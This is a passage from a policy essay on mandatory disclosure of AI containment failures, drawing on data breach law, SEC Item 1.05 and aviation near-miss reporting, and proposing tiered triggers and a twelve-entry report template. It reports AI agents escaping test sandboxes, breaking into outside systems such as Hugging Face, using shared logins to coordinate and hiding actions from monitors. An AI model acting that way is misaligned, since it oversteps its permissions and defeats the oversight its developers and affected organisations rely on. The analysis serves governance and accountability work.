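A company may hedge honestly, because it often doesn't know whose data the thief copied. But a reader can't tell whether the company investigated and remained unsure or hardly looked, since "We have found no evidence" is true in both cases. AI developers use the same phrase, which would be much more informative if they also said which records they had searched and which were missing.

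The worst breaches also seem to get the least readable letters. *An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability* covers 512 breaches at 281 US companies from 2012 to 2015. Letters about more severe breaches were longer and more complex, and contained fewer numbers. A serious breach takes more explaining, which could account for the length. It's harder to find an innocent reason for including fewer numbers, because a serious breach should give a company more to count.

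### Do the laws reduce identity theft?

Most research on the laws' benefits measures identity theft, because many states said they passed the laws to prevent it. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011) estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

States adopted their laws at different times. California's took effect in 2003, eight more states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and five still had no law at the end of 2009. The researchers therefore compared the change in a state that had just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had not.

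Their data came from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They counted complaints in each of the 50 states for 16 half-year periods, a total of 800 observations. Their statistical model included a baseline for each state, to account for lasting differences between states, and an adjustment for each period, to account for national trends. They also controlled for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit reports. When a state adopted a notification law, they attributed any remaining change in complaints to that law.

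This design would mislead if states had passed laws because identity theft was surging. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. A new law might also make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide some of the benefit. The result held when they used newspaper coverage to control for this.

The estimate is still uncertain. A late draft estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a plausible range from 1.7% to 9.8%. Measuring identity theft per 100,000 people instead of in percentage terms gives a reduction of about 4%, with weaker statistical evidence.

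An earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found that the laws reduced identity theft by just 2% (Schneier 2009, *State Data Breach Notification Laws*), which was too small to distinguish from chance. A banking newsletter announced that the laws did not reduce identity theft. In *Please read more carefully*, the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and that the data might be too poor to show one. The higher estimate from the longer period supports his objection.

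The size of the effect is also puzzling. The published summary describes a reduction in identity theft *caused by breaches*, but the complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including from stolen wallets. By the highest estimate the researchers cite, breaches caused 35% of known cases. At that share, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about a sixth for the total to fall by 6%.

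That is a large reduction to expect from letters that many people ignore. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring used it. Better security at companies could explain some of the reduction. However, the researchers could not observe security directly, and stricter laws had no larger effect than lenient ones.

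### Which parts of the laws help

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the data to 2020 and estimated the effect of individual provisions. The study compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, with weights chosen so that identity theft reports had followed the same path before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in reports after adoption.

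| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data if the key was stolen too | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

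The result for the duty to notify a regulator is the most useful for AI laws. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, using data to 2015 and a different method, also linked this duty to less identity theft. Kesari cannot say exactly why the duty helps, but suggests that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than the average consumer.

The 9.3% figure makes the evidence for fixed deadlines look much stronger than it is. The method works only if the artificial twin closely matched the real state before the change, and the match was about four times worse for time limits than for any other provision, by Kesari's measure of overall mismatch. Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite, that time limits were linked to more identity theft. Most of the limits were 45, 60 or 90 days, so neither study helps much in deciding whether 72 hours is better than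 15 days.

A strict deadline can also give a company a reason to distort the facts. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes an incentive to manipulate the details of an incident to delay disclosing it, for instance because the company has not yet fixed the weakness. An investigator would need dated internal records to catch this.

Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, whose work Kesari discusses, detected no effect of the laws on the number of reported breaches or on identity theft. The studies that found a benefit used different methods and emphasised different outcomes. All of these studies may understate a law's effect, because companies operating nationally may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. A strict state's law would then also change companies' behaviour in the states researchers use for comparison.

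### Penalties for late, incomplete and hidden reports

Regulators have punished companies for reporting late, for reporting too little and for not reporting at all, and the amounts differ enormously.

In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and keeping inadequate records of it. A bug had made some Android users' protected tweets public. Twitter's American parent company had identified a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but its Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, learned of it only on 7 January. The subsidiary reported the breach the next day, but the Commission decided that the subsidiary should have known about it by 3 January.

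Booking.com reported a data breach 22 days after the 72-hour deadline. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into revealing their login details and taken data on more than 4,000 customers, including the credit card details of almost 300. The company learned of the problem on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch data-protection authority on 7 February. The authority fined it €475,000.

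A report can also be on time but incomplete. In December 2024, the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts worldwide, about 3 million of them in Europe. Of the fine, €8 million was for leaving out information that Meta could and should have included in its report, and €3 million was for failing to document the breaches properly. These two failures made up about 4% of the total. The other €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the design of the product.

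On these figures, European regulators treat bad reporting as a minor fault compared with bad security. That seems fair for a company that reports a few days late, but it is risky as a general rule. Twitter and Booking.com both reported their breaches late, and those reports led to their fines. Under the inequality from Laube and Böhme's model, a company that fears a fine for lateness may find silence more attractive each day, unless the penalty for silence is much higher.

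In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for finding flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach in November 2017, and the following year Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

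Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, also faced criminal charges. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when a new one occurred, and Sullivan hid the new breach from the agency. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

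The conviction shows that an executive can be held personally liable for concealment, but it would be hard to repeat after an AI containment failure. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation that was already under way. The other charge required someone to have committed a felony, and if an AI agent broke in by itself, there may be no human crime to conceal. Lawmakers who want to deter executives from hiding AI incidents would probably have to create a new offence.

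### Notice fatigue and deterrence

Romanosky and colleagues quote the law professor Fred Cate, who argued that a notice does too little if a breach causes harm, leaving the victim to sort out the problem, and is an unnecessary expense if it doesn't. Cate also argued that people who receive too many notices stop paying attention.

The evidence gives this some support. Many people ignore the letters, and Kesari found that identity theft reports rose by almost 5% where companies had to send notices even about breaches they considered low-risk. He found little evidence that the rise came from notices prompting more people to report identity theft, rather than from an increase in the crime itself.

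Supporters reply that notices can work even if nobody reads them, because sending them costs money and embarrasses the company, which gives it a reason to improve its security. Schneier makes the economic argument that without the law, other people bear much of the cost of a breach, and that the law shifts some of it back onto the company that could have prevented it.

The cost to companies has often been modest. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profits were up by 47%. The small share-price falls after voluntary disclosures also suggest that embarrassment alone is a weak deterrent. Deterrence more plausibly explains why telling a regulator helps, since a regulator can follow up with questions and fines.

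Other critics, Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin, argued that notification laws were unnecessary because businesses such as banks and shops already bore most of the cost of identity theft and so had enough reason to prevent it. This argument does not apply to AI developers. Hugging Face had to investigate and clean up after OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had much less at stake in that damage than Hugging Face did.

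Notice fatigue is also a smaller problem for public reports than for letters. Every recipient of a letter is expected to do something, whereas a report on a developer's website takes up time only for people who choose to read it. Specialists read such reports closely. After OpenAI's disclosure, for example, Anthropic searched its own test runs. Fatigue is a good reason to be selective about affected-party notices and about what a regulator has to examine urgently, but a poor reason to keep near misses secret.

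### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The findings on concealment apply most strongly to AI developers, because they know more about their own incidents than outsiders do. The companies in Amir and colleagues' sample had the same advantage, but AI developers' is often bigger. Two of the three victims in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing, and OpenAI confirmed the DSEwiki episode only after outsiders had exposed it.

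Anthropic's July disclosure may not be a counterexample, even though no outsider had discovered those incidents. It came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when anyone following the story had reason to suspect that other developers had similar problems. Under the model, companies disclose more readily at such times. Anthropic may also have wanted to be open regardless, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test will be whether developers still volunteer bad news when people are paying less attention.

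The research on the quality of breach notices also applies well to reports of AI containment failures, because a developer whose own agent caused the damage is at least as tempted to write vaguely as a company that was breached.

The identity theft estimates suggest that mandatory reporting can reduce harm and that a regulator should be among the recipients, but they can't be used to predict how many containment failures a reporting law would prevent. A better measure for AI would be how often other developers find and fix a weakness in their own systems after reading about it in a report.

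Researchers will also find it hard to repeat the state-by-state comparisons for AI reporting laws. California's SB 53 took effect a year before New York's RAISE Act will, a staggered start like the one that made the breach studies possible. But the same few developers are subject to both laws and run their tests without regard to state borders, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Researchers will instead have to follow individual incidents and check what developers knew against what they reported.

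## How serious must an incident be before it has to be disclosed?

California's SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in because nobody got hurt and the damage fell far short of $1 billion. A law's trigger is the test that decides whether a developer must report an event. It can require a report once somebody has suffered enough harm, once the incident is important enough to the company's investors, or whenever a listed event happens, whatever the result.

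### Harm, investors or the event itself

A disclosure rule triggered by harm is the easiest to defend politically, because it produces few reports and each describes something that plainly matters. But the amount of harm often depends on luck. The sandbox at Larch, the invented developer, would have failed in the same way if the agent had seen only a list of file names instead of copying 300 client records. The developer may also not know how much harm its agent did, because some of the evidence is in the victim's systems.

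An investor trigger is more flexible than a list of harms, which somebody has to keep up to date. Listed companies also already employ lawyers to apply investor triggers. However, this kind of trigger measures an incident's importance to the company's owners, who may lose nothing when an agent damages somebody else's system.

Under an event trigger, certain events must be reported whatever their result. Aircraft operators in the US must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a fire in flight, a flight-control failure or a mid-air collision, even if everybody lands safely. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal for California would similarly require developers to report whenever a model circumvents its controls. A developer can usually tell from its logs whether that happened, without forecasting anything. But any list of events will include some trivial ones and omit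 some serious ones that nobody foresaw.

### What counts as important to an investor

In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company left out when it asked shareholders to approve an asset sale. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, or that the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, 2025).

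That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic had publicly denied that it was in merger talks and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Basic's side argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Court held instead that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company, so an unlikely event can be material before it happens if its effect would be large enough.

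The Court did not tell companies to multiply the two, but multiplication is the simplest way to see how the test works. Suppose Larch is a listed company with an annual profit of $1 billion. Cleaning up after the break-in at the accounting firm costs it $200,000. While reviewing the logs, the security chief finds the same hole in every sandbox Larch uses. The chief estimates a 2% chance that, before Larch can rebuild them, an agent will get into a bank's payment system and leave Larch with a $10 billion bill:

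expected loss = 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

The expected loss is a thousand times the cost of the clean-up. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected loss to the developer | Share of annual profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larch counts only the clean-up | $200,000 | 0.02% |
| 2% chance of a $10 billion bill | $200 million | 20% |
| 0.1% chance of a $10 billion bill | $10 million | 1% |
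| 2% chance, but Larch pays only a tenth of the damage | $20 million | 2% |
| 2% chance of a $10 billion bill, at a developer with $60 billion in profit | $200 million | 0.3% |

Accountants often start by treating anything under 5% of profit as immaterial, although SEC staff have long warned companies not to rely on that figure alone. By this rough standard, Larch would have to disclose at a 2% chance but not at 0.1%. Current estimates of the chance that an AI agent will break into a bank aren't precise enough to distinguish 2% from 0.1%. A $10 billion bill could also bankrupt Larch, so its investors might care about the risk more than the expected loss suggests. The same bill would be two months' profit for the larger developer, though the bank's customers face the same danger from either company.

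### Four business days from the decision

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) applied the materiality test to cybersecurity when it added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. A company that decides an incident is material must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company.

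The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no fixed deadline for it. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time for assessing severity. A company that already knows intruders reached its most important systems also can't wait for complete information before deciding.

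The SEC reasoned that companies can rarely judge materiality on the day they discover an incident, and that by the time they can, they should already have most of the information the form requires. That makes a four-day deadline workable. But the period before the judgment, which is the longest part of the wait, has no fixed limit. If Larch found the copied records on 20 March and concluded on 20 April that the incident was material, it could still file on time in late April, provided it could justify the month in between.

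Some commenters asked the SEC for a numerical trigger, such as costs above a certain percentage of revenue. The SEC refused, because an incident can do serious damage that is hard to quantify, like harm to a company's reputation. It also reminded companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors. By contrast, SB 53 sets a $1 billion minimum, and its deception clause lets an unsure developer stay silent.

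### How companies have used the rule

Larger companies have had to comply since December 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig, many filed under Item 1.05 in the first few months but hedged about whether the incident was material, or said it was not. They seem to have feared being second-guessed later if they stayed silent.

In May 2024 Gerding (2024), the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* suggests announcing immaterial or still unassessed incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. Gerding worried that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for major ones, and vice versa. A company that later finds the incident material must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that finding.

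Companies appear to have followed this advice. Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that disclosed new incidents between April 2024 and early 2025, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Six of the 15 specified a material impact on their finances or operations, which no company had done before. None of the follow-up filings confirmed a material impact. They also left out when the company had learned the new information, so readers could not check whether it had met the four-day deadline for amendments.

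Companies still file under both headings, Item 1.05 and Item 8.01. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of SEC filing data, contrasts two cases from 2026. The drug company Amgen filed under Item 1.05 after an intruder accessed patients' health information and proprietary data. Upbound Group used Item 8.01 and called its incidents "not material" based on the facts known so far.

The voluntary filings are the more encouraging part of this record for AI, because even a vague mandatory trigger seems to have led companies to report incidents that fell below it. But these filings, made under Item 8.01, tend to be much shorter because Item 1.05's content requirements don't apply to them.

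A company can postpone an Item 1.05 filing if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a national-security risk can justify 60 more days. The SEC has to approve any delay beyond that.

In the best-known case, AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied call and text records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July, 12 weeks after learning of it. In its Item 1.05 filing, the company wrote that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations and was not reasonably likely to have one on its finances. Customers whose records were stolen might have considered the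 theft more serious.

### Attempts to repeal it

Item 1.05 has had opponents from the start. In *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, Anagnosti and Llewellyn (2025) recount that two SEC commissioners objected when the agency adopted the rules and that a resolution in Congress to overturn them failed. In May 2025 five banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that public filings conflict with confidential reports to other agencies, confuse investors and help ransomware gangs extort their victims.

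The objection that disclosure rules can help extortionists has some basis. In November 2023 a gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The objection is weaker against reports on containment failures, since usually no criminal is waiting for a payment.

The five groups repeated their request in April 2026. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), which the securities industry association wrote with the other four, also asks the SEC to narrow its definition of an incident if it keeps its cybersecurity rules. The current definition covers events that jeopardise a company's systems or data, so it can include near misses. The groups prefer the definition used by US banking regulators, which requires actual harm and would exclude most near misses.

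The SEC has not granted the request so far, and Item 1.05 remains in force. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a wider proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" with a target date of October. The proposal that followed on 13 November concerned executive and director pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

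New securities rules for AI incidents look unlikely under the SEC's current leadership. Its chair, Paul Atkins, declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures on AI risks, a decision SIFMA welcomed in its letter. When the agency proposed repealing its climate disclosure rules in May 2026, it called materiality the "North Star" of disclosure, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

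### Why the investor test fits AI incidents badly

Item 1.05 applies to companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC, mainly because their shares trade publicly. These include the AI developers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Foreign companies with US listings, such as Alibaba, use a different form. Of the three developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, only Meta had to consider Item 1.05, because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time.

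A private developer comes under these rules when it sells shares to the public, and it must then describe its material risks in the offering documents. Securities fraud law also protects people who buy shares privately. It forbids misleading those investors, but a company does not usually break it by telling the public nothing.

Even for a listed developer, the rule may not cover a containment failure. Its definition requires a risk to "a registrant's information systems or any information residing therein", where the registrant is the filing company. If OpenAI had been listed, its agents' takeover of its own package server would probably have met the definition. Meta's model, by contrast, made changes inside another company's systems, and Meta has not described any risk to its own. A listed victim might have to report the same event, but the duty would again fall on the organisation that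 knows least about the agent.

The developer's size is a further problem. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so a $100 million loss would equal less than six hours of revenue, while a far smaller loss could bankrupt a small company. Meta would also have to be held liable before it bore the loss at all.

The SEC's approach reduces this problem a little, because companies must also consider harm to their reputation, lawsuits and investigations by regulators. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in might have been material to OpenAI, had it been a listed company, on the day the break-in became public. But an incident that stays secret does little to a company's reputation. The rule leaves the developer to judge whether an incident is material, and a developer that expects nobody to find out can more easily persuade itself that it isn't. Amir and colleagues' study of concealed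 cyberattacks suggests that companies are most likely to keep quiet when investors suspect nothing.

These limits aren't faults in securities law, which exists to protect investors. Securities law can't replace an AI reporting law, but it can supplement one, for example by stopping a listed developer from describing a break-in as only a risk after it has happened.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem fifty years ago. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

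The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and hazards in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the reports, sometimes call the sender for more detail, and remove anything that identifies the people involved. NASA alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard and publishes many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

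The FAA also waives its usual penalty for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days and meets certain other conditions. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record that the violation took place.

The argument for collecting near misses is that serious accidents are too rare to reveal every weakness, while harmless failures with the same causes happen more often. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. OpenAI's staff saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had been required to report that access, someone would have had to record what happened and decide how to respond. That might not have been enough, since the staff who investigated an alert in June advised letting the test continue.

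The case of Irregular, the testing company, is closer to that of the two airlines. Its faulty set-up exposed both Anthropic and Meta. If either developer had noticed an open connection before its model attacked anyone, it could have warned the other through a shared system.

NASA's system would not work perfectly for AI. About 100,000 aviation reports come in each year from a very large workforce, so removing names and flight details protects the sender. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual escape might identify the developer. A confidential channel would still be useful to employees. People at OpenAI knew about the takeover of DSEwiki for weeks before outsiders exposed it, and such a channel would have let them report it to a neutral body without going to the press. But the public also needs reports from the companies.

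### Objections to reporting near misses

Reports of near misses could overwhelm the people who have to read them. Full reports on each of the tens of thousands of odd episodes that developers and researchers were reviewing in late September would be useless. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about burying shareholders in trivia. The aviation system handles its volume of reports because they are short and analysts pick out the urgent ones. An AI rule could similarly require a few lines on most near misses and limit reporting to defined events, such as an agent reaching a network its developer meant to close off. Strange behaviour inside a working sandbox would not count.

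Public lists of near misses could also alarm people needlessly, and they would make the developer that searches hardest look the most dangerous. Publishing the amount of testing alongside the number of failures would help. Readers would judge Anthropic's four incidents differently if they knew that the company searched about 481 million transcripts. But readers should not use such figures to rank developers, because companies run different tests and count incidents differently. Gerding's separation of material from immaterial filings suggests also labeling minor events clearly, so that nobody mistakes them for serious ones.

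The objection I find hardest to answer is that developers might stop looking for incidents. Anthropic chose to search its old test runs, and a company that must publish everything it finds has a reason to search less. The aviation system partly addresses this problem with its waiver. An AI law could waive regulatory fines for a near miss that the developer finds and reports promptly, but keep them for one it hides. Victims would keep their right to compensation. Developers would still have embarrassment to fear, so the law would also need to require a minimum amount of monitoring, as the Institute for Law & AI proposes.

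### A trigger with tiers

A tiered trigger matches the length of the report to what the agent did. A single threshold would be either too high to cover the Hugging Face break-in or so low that every stray connection would require a long report. The table shows how a tiered trigger might sort four types of incident.

| What the agent did | Example | Harm trigger, as in SB 53 | Investor trigger | Tiered trigger |
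| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke into an outside system, or tried to | Hugging Face | No report | Depends on the developer's size and finances | Full public report, regulator report and affected-party notice |
| Used an outsider's open system for its own purposes | DSEwiki | No report | Almost certainly no report | Short public report and affected-party notice |
| Left its sandbox but affected nobody else | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No report | Almost certainly no report | Regulator report and short public report |
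| Tried to leave its sandbox and failed | A blocked connection | No report | No report | Internal record, with totals published periodically |

The tiers depend on actions that a developer can find in its transcripts and network logs, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the cost of the damage. Using somebody else's leaked password would count as breaking in, even if the password worked on the first try.

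An attempted break-in belongs in the top tier because its success may depend on the victim. In the British case, only a volunteer maintainer's refusal kept an agent's malicious code out of a public software project. If only successful attacks counted, that attempt would not have to be disclosed, because the maintainer refused the code. The top tier should also include attempts where the developer or tester had set no technical limit for the agent to break, as in this case.

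A developer should have to file a full public report instead of a short one if an agent hid its actions from the people monitoring it, or if the incident repeats a failure the developer already knew about. The second condition would stop a developer from filing the same minor report month after month. In its letter, SIFMA complains that the SEC's similar phrase, "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", does not make clear which events belong together or over what period. An AI rule could address this by grouping failures in which an agent exploits the same flaw or misconfiguration, however far apart they occur.

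Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to publish at least a short report on the internet access its staff noticed in May, and a full report on the renewed access on 8 July if that access came through the same weakness. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days later, so even a well-designed disclosure threshold would have helped Hugging Face only if the first report had led somebody to act.

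## What must a credible report contain?

When a developer's AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the developer's public report should have twelve entries. The table gives weak and adequate versions of these entries for Larch, the invented developer whose agent copied an accounting firm's client records. Larch could truthfully publish nearly every weak entry. The adequate entries add a few details to the story.

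| Entry | Weak | Adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | "In March we identified an issue." | Escape 3 March, first alert 5 March, recognition 16 March, judgement of seriousness 20 March, publication 30 April |
| Model and safeguards | "A research model" | Name and version; classifiers off, safety training unchanged |
| Task and instructions | "A routine security test" | Find hidden text on a practice server; the prompt set no limits on other servers; full wording attached |
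| Permissions and environment | "A secure sandbox" | Command line and package installer; no internet access intended, but one connection open |
| Actions | "Accessed an external system" | Logged in to one outside server, copied 300 records, changed nothing, failed to enter two other servers |
| Affected parties | "We have contacted a third party." | An accounting firm, anonymous at its own request; first warning 16 March, full details 21 March |
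| Detection path | "Our team discovered the activity." | Engineer closed the 5 March alert as a glitch; a colleague found the break-in by chance on 16 March |
| Harm and uncertainty | "No evidence of misuse" | 300 records copied, Larch's copies deleted; the firm's own logs before 10 March are missing |
| Cause | "A misconfiguration" | A February update opened the connection, and nobody tested it afterwards |
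| Remedies | "We have strengthened our safeguards." | Connection closed 16 March, outside test passed 2 April; other sandboxes due by 31 May |
| Similar incidents | "An isolated event" | One blocked attempt in January; a search of 40,000 earlier runs found no others |
| Withheld material | "We omitted some details for security." | The firm's name and all passwords, permanently; one software flaw, until 15 June; nothing else |

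### What existing templates leave out

No published template has all twelve entries, mostly because their designers had other kinds of report in mind. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, designed the OECD's template so that anyone, including a victim or a bystander, could fill it in. They gathered 88 candidate criteria from four existing resources and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional. A bystander may know neither, but a developer knows which model it was running. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may want more information from people with privileged access.

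Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains a list for governments that want to make reporting compulsory. The list covers near misses and gives much more space to harm and to the developer's technical documents. Ezell and colleagues wanted to help investigators find out why an agent misbehaved, so they give most detail about the agent and hardly mention its victims.

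| Entry | Perset and colleagues, for the OECD | Dixon and Frase, for CSET | Ezell and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | First known date, optional | Start and end dates | Timestamps in the logs |
| Model and safeguards | Name and version, optional | System and model cards; existing safeguards | Exact version, settings, link to public documents |
| Task and instructions | Type of task, optional | Purpose of the system | Prompts, redacted where sensitive |
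| Permissions and environment | Level of autonomy, optional | Sector and location | Each tool, its version and what it allows |
| Actions | Description | Incident or near miss | Redacted logs |
| Affected parties | Type, optional | Identity, and whether they used the system | No entry |
| Detection path | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Harm and uncertainty | Severity and type; amount optional | Type, plus seven severity factors | No entry |
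| Cause | The AI system's link to the incident | Technical and other factors | Factors in the system, its context and its decisions |
| Remedies | Actions taken, optional | Incident response | Change logs, kept for investigators |
| Similar incidents | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Withheld material | No entry | No entry | No entry |

All three lack entries for how the developer noticed the incident, whether anything similar had happened before, and what the developer left out of the report. A regulator can do without these entries because it can ask the developer, but readers of a public report can't ask, so the report has to include them.

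Proposals from 2026 differ from older ones on how much a developer should explain at the start. The OECD and CSET templates sort causes into detailed categories from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues would accept suspected causes in the first report and leave the full analysis to later reports linked to it by an ID number. They also want reports to describe what the system did without explaining why, which is good advice, as OpenAI's posts show. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" its models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to their test. Five weeks later it added apparently impossible tasks and messages between agents to its explanation, but its plain description of the break-in needed no such revision.

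But Sidhu and colleagues designed their monitoring guidelines for AI systems already in use. Their form's list of intended uses includes medical diagnosis and hiring, but a developer reporting on an internal hacking test would have to tick "other". The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer all happened in tests.

Other work from this year focuses more on whether reports exist than on what they contain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on criteria such as whether they have an official reporting channel, cover near misses, and have formal arrangements for sharing information or notifying the public. A country could meet all of these criteria while accepting one-paragraph reports like those under California's SB 53.

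### Dates and missed signals

Readers need all five moments in the timeline to distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure. One company may take three months to notice a break-in and then report it the next day, while another notices the same day but waits three months to report it. If both reports give only the dates of the break-in and of publication, readers can't tell which company was slow to notice and which was slow to report.

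The start of an incident is the hardest moment to identify. In its August report, OpenAI traced events back to 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package server. The incident lasted 84 days if counted from that date, but only two if counted from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer should list each step and state which one it treats as the start.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, which lets a company publish early without pretending to be certain. They define the end date as the day the AI system returned to normal. This definition is less suitable for break-ins, because a developer can switch off its agents in a minute, but the passwords they stole keep working until somebody changes them. The end date of a break-in should be the day the stolen access stopped working.

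Knowing how a failure was detected helps readers judge whether the developer would notice the next one. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audits existing report forms, checks whether they ask how someone discovered the problem, for instance through testing or monitoring. A one-word answer isn't enough. OpenAI could have answered "monitoring" on 21 July, because an alert on 19 July started its investigation, but readers would still have known nothing about the signals of late May, 27 June and 5 July.

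An adequate entry lists each signal, says what staff decided and explains why. It doesn't have to name junior employees. OpenAI's August report still doesn't explain some decisions, such as why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. The reason matters because better alerts would help if staff lacked information, but not much if they understood what the agents were doing and considered it acceptable.

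### The model and its surroundings

To judge whether the product they use could do the same thing, customers need to know which safeguards the developer had switched off. OpenAI later repeated its hacking test with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT normally has, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but less so for anyone whose systems OpenAI's research models could reach.

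The entry should also identify the exact version of the model, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same one. Dixon and Frase rely partly on documents that developers publish when they release a model, as do Ezell and colleagues. An internal prototype may have neither these documents nor a public name, in which case the report has to describe it. In August, OpenAI wrote that its prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Readers learn more about the incident from this description than they would have from a name.

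The entry on permissions and environment should state what the developer meant the agent to reach and what it could actually reach. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the agent broke through a barrier or used access it already had. On 21 July, OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the models had got out through an unknown software flaw. In August it added that it had given many agents the same login for the package server. The agents used that login to build their first message board, without exploiting a flaw. A reader of the first post would conclude, correctly, that the models were unusually skilled, but wouldn't know that the environment had also made it easy for them to cooperate.

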